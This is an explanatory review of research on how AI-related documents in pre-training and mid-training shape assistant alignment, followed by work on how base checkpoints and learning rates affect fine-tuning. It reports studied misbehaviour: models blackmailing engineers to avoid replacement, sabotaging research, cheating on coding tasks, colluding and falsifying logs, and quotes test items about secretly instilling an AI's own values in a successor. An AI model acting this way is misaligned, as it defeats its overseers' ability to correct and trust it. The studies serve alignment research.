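Documents about AI in a model's training text can change how the finished assistant behaves, at least in situations close to those the documents describe. The evidence is much weaker for realistic tasks, and a small amount of fine-tuning in the opposite direction can undo the change.

Researchers cannot tell where a trait came from by examining only the finished assistant. Suppose an assistant threatens an engineer to avoid being shut down. It might have learned this from science fiction in its pre-training text or from badly chosen rewards, or its safety training might never have covered such a case. The transcript would look the same whichever explanation was true. To find the cause, researchers have to change the text at one stage, keep everything else the same, and retrain the model, starting from random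 weights if that stage is pre-training.

### Early work on preferences in pre-training

Developers normally pre-train on whatever text they have and use post-training to remove the unwanted behavior a model learns from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent models from learning that behavior during pre-training. They compared five training objectives that take human preferences into account, aiming for models that produced fewer insults, less private information and less faulty code.

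Conditional training worked best overall. A second model scores the training text, and a special token $c$ marks each stretch as good or bad. The model being trained learns $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$, the probability of the next token given the text so far and the marker. It still learns from the bad text, but as an example of bad text. To get good text, the user starts the prompt with the "good" marker.

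This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, and performance on other tasks stayed about the same. It also worked much better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on feedback. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), notes two exceptions: one of the other objectives better resisted deliberate attempts to provoke toxic text, and filtering out the bad text gave better results on a programming test.

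The LessWrong forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* describes *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini, Goyal, Sam and colleagues, as the next step. Their methods included paraphrasing harmful material to add context, so that a model could learn about it without learning to imitate it.

Korbak and colleagues measured properties of the text a model writes, while a later hypothesis, self-fulfilling misalignment, concerns the character it plays. The web contains many novels, films and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model trained to predict this text, and then told that it is an AI assistant, may predict that the assistant will do the same.

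### Four models trained from scratch

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model expects from a given persona. In terms of the persona selection model, this is the base model's starting guess about the Assistant, before any evidence from post-training.

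They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. All four trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the test format familiar. A complete run cost about $35,000 in computing. The models differed in what their training text contained about AI:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including whatever people had written about AI.
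- **Filtered:** the same text without most of the material about AI. A keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data, and the team filled the gap with more of the remaining text.
- **Misaligned examples:** the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
- **Aligned examples:** the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents in which an AI considers the harmful action and rejects it.

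The filter removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or HAL 9000, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". It therefore also removed a lot of harmless writing about technology from the model's training data.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The base models picked the letter of an action after a prompt that began "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)". The team averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, half of them with the options swapped.

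Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each one, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind showing an AI in a similar situation. The documents included news reports, lectures and film plots. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the models wrote no documents for them.

On the article questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the one with misaligned examples and 9% for the one with aligned examples. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order. Adding aligned examples therefore had a much larger effect than removing misaligned ones, and misaligned examples spread throughout training had little effect.

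A model that picked letters at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The scores of 40% to 51% are close to that, so they are weak evidence that ordinary web text disposes a model to misbehave. They could also mean that these models make no firm prediction about what an AI would do. The scores of 9% and 6% are too far from chance for that explanation.

### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training. They also trained versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in mid-training, roughly the last tenth of the run, or only in an extra stage at the end. These late versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text instead of 5.5 billion. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, the prompt described the model as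 "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Training text | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misaligned examples in mid-training only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Misaligned examples at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
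| Aligned examples in mid-training only | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Aligned examples at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

After post-training, the model given aligned examples throughout pre-training was still 25 points better than the unfiltered one. But the largest gap had shrunk by more than half. When the prompt was only "You are an AI assistant", the two models given their documents at the very end of pre-training differed by 73 points before post-training and 33 points after it.

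The result in the third row is hard to explain. The model trained on misaligned examples throughout ended up with a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered one, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly is easier to train away from it. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the models trained on the same kind of documents late ended up worse than the unfiltered one. The team also could not explain why the third-row model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply at the start of mid-training, while it was still training on misaligned documents.

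The late versions are the most useful result for developers, because adding aligned documents to an existing base model takes far less compute than pre-training a new one and, in this experiment, gave most of the benefit. Capability fell modestly on average. Over seven benchmarks, the unfiltered model scored 49%, the model with aligned examples throughout training 45%, and the two late versions 47%. Some individual drops were large. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, the score fell from 66% to 55% when aligned examples were included throughout training. Each model was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of that drop is due to chance.

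### What the multiple-choice questions can show

The synthetic documents closely resemble the questions. Language models wrote thousands of documents for each article question, and many describe almost the same choice as the question does. The textbook questions are a partial check because they have no matching documents. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about the same well-known risks. A model could do well on both sets by learning that the AI behaves well in stories about deception or shutdown.

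Another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained models on stories with admirable AI characters that were not about these risks, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories improved the scores much less than the targeted documents did. Tice and colleagues say the main reason may be that the targeted documents resemble the questions more closely. They also suggest that most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and that models of this size may be too weak to generalise from a kind companion to a high-stakes dilemma.

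The effects were narrow in other tests too. The aligned documents hardly changed the models' scores on the five standard personality traits, and post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism. The aligned documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four models gave broadly misaligned answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

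The post-training was a weak test of whether the effects last, because its safety examples dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, such as requests for dangerous information, and rarely with an AI's own deception or pursuit of power. Two other models of similar size, trained without any of these documents, had fuller post-training and scored much better in mathematics than the experimental models. With the same system prompt, OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 13% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 8%. Ordinary training can therefore match the rate reached with the aligned documents, and the documents may add less to a stronger model.

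Tice and colleagues concede most of these limits. They say they trained many small models instead of a few capable ones to compare more kinds of data, and that the questions measure what a model tends to choose, not what it could carry out. They also tested whether the questions detect misalignment. GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time with a normal prompt and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. The models with emergent misalignment also scored much worse on the questions than before. These checks show that the answers track misalignment in some cases, but they don't show that a model that answers well will also act well.

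### A replication at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a much stronger model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on as many tokens of the misaligned ones, and left a third copy unchanged. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

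On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, even after reinforcement learning. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models did much better overall. On the textbook questions, the differences were smaller still.

The pattern did not hold in more realistic tests. The chat tests included real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to provoke deception, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. On most of the chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the model trained on *misaligned* documents did best. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores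 did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. If so, the documents' subject matters more than the example they set, unlike in self-fulfilling misalignment. This explanation would also fit the awkward result in the original experiment.

The replication is also limited, because it tested only one set of documents in one amount, added after pre-training and without ordinary text mixed in. The model trained on aligned documents did best on agent tests about colluding with other AIs and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking a long document. With so many tests and only one run of each kind, we would expect a few good results by chance.

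### Documents in Anthropic's production models

Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion with different documents. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios where the models were about to be replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed this largely to a gap in the company's safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat and did not cover cases in which the model acts by itself with tools. They argue that in those cases the model falls back on what its pre-training text suggests an AI would do, and much of the text about AI is science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

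To change the fallback, they trained base models on synthetic documents before fine-tuning. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, often with the character's reasoning and feelings written out. With a large set of both kinds, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories were about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

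Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it changed several other things at the same time, so we can't conclude that the documents explain how those models behave. One of the other changes was ordinary chat training. When the team fine-tuned a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice, average misbehaviour on three tests, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. The right post-training data can thus correct behaviour that the team traces to pre-training.

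It is also debatable whether this counts as pre-training. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* points out that Anthropic trains on the documents after pre-training and before reinforcement learning, so the stage could count as mid-training or as the first step of post-training. Another commenter objects that the reinforcement learning in the persistence test covered only harmlessness. Training a model to be helpful or to complete difficult tasks might weaken the effect, and OpenAI's experiment, which used that sort of training, found little benefit outside the original questions.

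Training on stories worked for Anthropic but had little effect for Tice and colleagues. This may be because larger models generalise better from fiction, or because models learn more from stories that explain a character's reasons than from stories that only show good conduct. Nobody has tested the two sets of stories on the same model.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pre-training has only a minor influence on alignment compared with post-training. Its main evidence is that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. This is a fair description of ordinary conversations, but the blackmail scenarios are harder for that view to explain, because there the assistant did behave like a character in a thriller. Both observations would make sense if post-training determines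 what a model does in familiar situations and pre-training matters more in unfamiliar ones. Confirming that would require pre-training a version of Claude without the science fiction, which Anthropic has not reported doing.

### When the fine-tuning leaves the motive open

Documents a model trains on before fine-tuning should matter most when the fine-tuning examples fit more than one motive. An assistant that always recommends the cheapest supplier might do so to save money or to favour small local firms that happen to be cheap. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of the intended values they had trained on beforehand. They call training on such descriptions model spec midtraining.

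Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how robust this is. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages, following either a fair-shares charter or the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one motive or the other. They then gave the models general instruction training, followed by 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases in which the motives conflicted.

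| Documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour price | 13% |
| Price | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Price | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The rows with ambiguous examples are some of the clearest evidence that earlier text can shape later behaviour, because the models had the same fine-tuning but made opposite choices. The other two rows show how easily that influence can disappear. The 2% was 164 examples.

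Bayes' rule, which the persona selection model uses, makes this less surprising. Examples that both motives predict equally well don't change the odds between them, however many there are. But if each conflicting example is 5% more probable when the clerk cares about price, 164 of them shift the odds toward that motive by a factor of 1.05¹⁶⁴, or about 3,000, which is enough to overturn a strong prior. The real models changed less completely than that, but the reasoning explains why the number of tokens in the documents gives so little protection.

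Asking the model trained on charter documents about its values in chat did not reveal the reversal. It could still recite the charter, and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, about as often after the contrary examples as without them.

Training on the documents also generalized poorly to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. In GLM-4.5-Air, training on charter documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. A smaller Gemma model improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the team replaced worked examples of these clauses in the documents with general descriptions. This is a problem for the most ambitious use of such documents, teaching conduct for situations that developers cannot demonstrate.

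The type of post-training also mattered. In another Gemma model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task. Most of these results come from a single run in a simple invented world. Baines and colleagues also expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

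Work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash also suggests that the later stage matters. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), McDougall, Conmy and Nanda followed Li and colleagues' approach and found that chat fine-tuning effectively instilled the traits, including in situations far from the training examples.

### Documents about animal welfare

Most developers already train their models to be honest and harmless, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a few documents on those values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) therefore studies compassion toward animals, a value that gets less attention. The researchers generated a few thousand documents, such as institutional reports and policy papers, in which AI systems get better results by taking animal welfare into account. The documents never told the reader to care about animals.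 The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and, for comparison, another copy on questions about animals that they had written with compassionate answers.

They then asked each model 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and other subjects, and had another language model grade the moral reasoning in the answers. The model trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The model trained on documents also became more compassionate towards people, although the documents did not discuss compassion towards people. Its results on standard safety and capability tests did not get worse.

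The comparison favours the documents, which contained 5.12 million tokens, compared with about 0.19 million in the question-and-answer condition, where only the answers count towards training. The Gemini model used as the grader had also written the documents, so it may have given higher scores to its own way of discussing animals.

After fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on documents no longer had an advantage over the other one. Commercial post-training uses hundreds of times as many examples, though a company could also use far more documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that developers may need to take special steps to preserve values learned from documents.

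### Do models drift back to their pre-training?

Machine learning models often lose recently learned behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a stronger claim, that a model given further training tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model, the faster it returns to its pre-training behaviour when it is trained in the opposite direction.

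Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing data. The next-token loss is also the average length of the code needed to store a text with the model's help, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity between them, and the larger dataset gets more. Ji and colleagues derive that when a small new dataset disturbs the model, the damage to its fit on each old dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

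$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of a dataset, and $\Delta_i$ is the increase in the distance between the model's distribution and that dataset's. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the stiffer one stretches less. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during supervised fine-tuning. By this rule, a disturbance would damage what the models learned from fine-tuning nearly 140 times as much as what they learned before it.

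The derivation pools all the data and so assumes that their order makes no difference, which is not true of real training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, 500 million tokens of aligned documents at the very end of training changed the base model more than 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout training did. So a dataset's size alone does not determine how strongly it affects a model.

The experimental evidence for rebound could also have another explanation. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models trained on more examples of good behaviour did better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour. Such fine-tuning rewards bad behaviour directly, and a model that starts further from that behaviour has more to change, so it could deteriorate faster even without any pull from pre-training.

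Fine-tuning on unrelated material is a cleaner test, because it pushes the model in neither direction. The December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported such a test as evidence of elasticity. After more training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, some models seemed to return to the misalignment rates they had before post-training. When the team repeated the test with much more data, 728 million tokens, the effect disappeared, and the models kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training. In a note added to the draft, the team wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves" and withdrew the claim.

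The animal-welfare result does not settle the matter either. The model lost a recently added value during unrelated training, which both elasticity and ordinary forgetting predict. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to show that a model moves towards its pre-training behaviour specifically, not just away from what it learned last.

### Moving a belief from one checkpoint to another

Testing a change to pre-training or mid-training text normally means repeating all of the post-training. Many researchers avoid this by training the finished assistant directly on synthetic documents, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh did in their main comparison. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that this shortcut has a side effect they call reality drift, in which the model starts to treat invented things as real, even ones the documents never mention.

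Their alternative, grafting, trains the base model on the documents, records how the weights change, and adds that change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The three terms on the right are the base model, the effect of the documents and the effect of the existing post-training. The method assumes that the two effects can be added, although in real training the second would depend on the first.

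The team tested it with documents that describe an AI with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself. They measured reality drift by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to "real" and "fictional" as descriptions of various names. These are the average probabilities of "real" for two fictional names in Qwen3-14B:

| Version of the model | Tyrell Corporation | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Before any documents | 3% | 1% |
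| Documents trained into the assistant | 53% | 55% |
| Documents grafted from the base model | 18% | 25% |

Both methods made the models treat the invented companies and people in the documents as real. Grafting did less damage than direct training to the consistency of the models' preferences, including in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. But it was less reliable at changing behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B scored 27 for showing the intended habit before any training on the documents, 75 after direct training and 43 after grafting, though a further round of training on conversations nearly closed the gap.

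These experiments show that a change learned by the base model can work inside the finished assistant. They are weaker evidence that such a change would survive post-training, because grafting adds it afterwards. To check the method, Nutter and colleagues gave one model real mid-training on the documents, followed by instruction tuning. On several tests of coherence, the grafted model resembled this model more closely than the directly trained model did. Using Olmo 3's public checkpoints, they confirmed that a single change learned on the base model could be added after supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, each time doing less damage than direct training. The method needs the assistant's base checkpoint, so outside researchers can't use it on models whose developers release only the finished version.

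## How does the choice of base checkpoint affect later training?

A base checkpoint's benchmark scores don't reliably predict how well it will perform after fine-tuning. Two checkpoints with similar scores can differ in how well they learn a new skill or how much they forget old ones. Much depends on how the developer set the learning rate towards the end of pre-training and on which text the model was trained on last.

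### Fine-tuning one checkpoint after another

Researchers study the effect of the base checkpoint by fine-tuning several checkpoints from one pre-training run in the same way and testing each before and after. In an early example, *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) used checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on single tasks, with 6,000 examples per task, and separately on a general instruction dataset.

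On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the base model improved early in pre-training and then levelled off, and fine-tuning did not raise its score at any checkpoint. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pre-training, but later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after fine-tuning. Pre-training had therefore improved something useful for MNLI that the base model's score did not show. Sun and Dredze write that early checkpoints gained more from fine-tuning than later ones, which is hard to reconcile with the MNLI results, where the gain grew as pre-training went on.

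Fine-tuning on a classification task also lowered the models' scores on tasks that require writing, such as summarising, by an average of 61%. Fine-tuning on writing tasks left classification scores almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that it preserved the ability to classify, because the base model had scored at about chance on those tasks to begin with. The checkpoint experiments covered only one small model, and Sun and Dredze did not repeat the training runs to measure random variation in the results.

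### Can a model have too much pre-training?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse. They used OLMo-1B and chose the learning rate for each checkpoint that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task. The base model improved throughout pre-training, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

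They call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the loss was only 2% or 3%. They did not find it in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, but a 7-billion-weight model had trained on only about 430. The experiments don't show whether this ratio determines when the problem starts. If it does, a 7-billion-weight model would need roughly 17 trillion tokens to reach that point.

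To find the cause, the team trained much smaller models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer pre-training makes a model better but also easier to damage, and past some point the extra damage outweighs the improvement.

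Springer and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$. It also gives the noise something more to disturb, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$, where $d$ is the network's width and $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In the ideal case, the loss after adding noise therefore changes by

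$$\Delta_n = \sigma_n\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the disturbed network's loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. Late in training, only weak features are left to learn, so more training raises this loss.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning changes the weights less, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Even with the rate tuned separately for each small model, very long pre-training eventually hurt performance on the new task in two of six cases, and on general web text in four.

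### Tokens or learning rate?

OLMo-1B's learning rate fell during pre-training, so its later checkpoints differ from the earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens seen. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate causes much of the later checkpoints' fragility.

Their explanation relies on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a low point. Take a single weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness. One training step at learning rate $\eta$ gives

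$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\lambda w = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the low point and lands further from it than it started, so the weight cannot settle in such a narrow valley. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights in wide valleys. When developers lower the rate, the weights can settle into narrower ones, where the larger steps of fine-tuning do more damage. Developers train real language models with more complicated methods, so this exact threshold may not apply.

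Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of checkpoints from five models by adding noise and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, trained at a constant learning rate for most of their runs. Their sharpness stayed flat during that time and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

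This is good evidence that the number of tokens is not the main cause. But developers often change the training data at the same point, and Rofin and colleagues accept that they have not proved causation. The final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation either, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and the ones trained longer were still more fragile. This might be because a longer run spends more steps at low rates.

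Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the learning rate directly. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, keeping the rate constant in some runs and lowering it in others, and searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each. The table shows how the constant-rate models compared, in points, with the best result from any schedule that lowered the rate:

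| Model and training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant-rate models were worse before fine-tuning and better after it in all six comparisons. The gains are small, and the 0.3-point gain in the first row is smaller than the difference between some of the schedules that lowered the rate. Yano and colleagues also found that lowering the rate made models two to three times as sharp, which fits Rofin and colleagues' explanation. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the advantage might not survive preference training or reinforcement learning.

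### Adding specialised data earlier

A company with its own documents, such as legal filings, usually saves them for fine-tuning, because adapting a finished base model is cheap. It could instead mix them into pre-training and then fine-tune on them as well. Researchers compared the two approaches using billion-weight models pre-trained on 200 billion tokens. The three specialised datasets covered music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs, and each had about 300 million tokens. In the heaviest mixture, a dataset made up 5% of the pre-training text, so the model went through it about 33 times.

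After fine-tuning, the models that had trained on the specialised data from the start had a lower loss on new text of the same kind, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. They had also forgotten less about general text. The 1.5% improvement on proofs was enough for the model to beat one three times its size that had trained on the proofs only during fine-tuning.

The difference seems to come from overfitting, which means learning the examples themselves instead of what they have in common. In fine-tuning, which uses only the specialised data, overfitting began after about five passes through the data. In pre-training, the general text mixed in with the specialised data limited it. The approach worked less well with small datasets. Repeating a set of 3 million tokens throughout a long run could make the model worse than ordinary pre-training would, and a set of 30 million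 worked better when added only in the last tenth of the run. The researchers also estimated that the smaller model's lower running costs would cover the cost of pre-training only after about a trillion tokens of use.

Mid-training is a less expensive way to add such data before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues tested when it helps, using models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. They mixed different kinds of data into the later part of pre-training, then fine-tuned the models on several tasks. These are the losses of the largest model on new examples of two of the tasks:

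| Data mixed with general web text | Code | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 |
| 12% mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 |
| 5% instructions (FLAN) | 2.174 | 0.942 |

Mid-training on code helped with code tasks and mid-training on mathematics helped with mathematics tasks, but mid-training on general instructions helped with neither. A simple comparison of how often each token occurs in two datasets predicted fairly well which mid-training data would help with which task.

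Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on forgetting. If fine-tuning takes small, plain gradient steps, the loss on pre-training text rises by at most

$$-\eta\sum_k \nabla J_P(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla J_T(\theta_k) \;+\; L\,\eta\,\bigl(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^{*}\bigr)$$

Here $J_P$ is the loss on pre-training text, $J_T$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data, $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint and $\theta_k$ are the weights after $k$ steps. $J_T^{*}$ is the lowest possible loss on the fine-tuning data, and $L$ is an upper limit on the sharpness of $J_P$. The sum raises the limit on forgetting when reducing the two losses requires moving the weights in opposite directions. The other term grows with $L$, the fine-tuning learning rate $\eta$, and how much the model still has to learn, which suitable mid-training reduces. The formula gives only an upper limit, so actual forgetting may be much lower.

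Liu and colleagues recommend keeping some general text in the mixture. In a model with 160 million weights, training on a mixture with 20% code led to a lower loss after fine-tuning on code (2.134) than switching entirely to code (2.219). But the mixture began after about 13 billion tokens and the switch after 83 billion, so timing could explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues also varied when they added the code. Mixing in 80% code from early in the run gave the best results, but late in the run, 80% was clearly worse than 10%. They suggest that models become less able to absorb a large change of data as training goes on. The learning rate was also falling in these runs, so they cannot separate a loss of flexibility in the model from the effect of smaller steps.

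### Judging a checkpoint by a trial fine-tune

NVIDIA built its evaluation of mid-training around such results. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's recipe for preparing base models to become coding agents, which edit files and run programs over many steps. The data include whole software projects, proposed code changes and the discussion of them, and records of AI agents at work. A fifth of the mixture is text repeated from earlier pre-training, to limit forgetting.

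The team wanted to judge each choice by the finished agent, so it gave the models under comparison identical supervised fine-tuning, on either 33 or 100 billion tokens. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion weights, 500 billion tokens of mid-training changed the results after the longer fine-tuning as follows:

| Test | Without mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 60.7% | 64.5% |
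| SWE-bench Multilingual (several programming languages) | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder problems) | 32.0% | 35.5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 22.6% | 23.6% |

The team had also tried tests that need no fine-tuning, such as bits per byte on unfamiliar code. Results on these tests improved with mid-training, but they did not track the final results closely enough to guide decisions. In one of the tests, LoCoDiff, a model must work out the final state of a file from its edit history. Lightning's score rose from 0% to 26.8% after the full 500 billion tokens of mid-training, but a run of only 10 billion tokens, half of them edit histories and similar data, raised it to 29.8%. A developer who relied on LoCoDiff would have preferred the shorter run only because its training data resembled the test.

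Trial fine-tuning can also be misleading. On the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, mid-training on 280 billion tokens raised the SWE-bench Multilingual score by 1.5 points after the shorter fine-tuning but lowered it by 1.1 after the longer one. Each result comes from a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of a point or two may be noise. Some of the benefit may come from extra practice, since the mid-training data included 50 billion tokens of agent records. When the team left these out of a shorter run, the gain on SWE-bench Verified fell from 3.8 points to 0.8. The team did not test whether using the same number of tokens for more pre-training or fine-tuning would have worked as well.

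### Differences that appear only later

Even a trial fine-tune can miss an important difference. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taken after 49 billion tokens of training. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety material described harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

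After fine-tuning, the models were within about a point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. The team then gave them identical preference training with DPO, aimed at helpfulness. They also gave two of the models reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Neither kind of training rewarded refusing, and the models' refusals of harmful requests fell:

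| Further training | Drop in refusals, web text last | Drop in refusals, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

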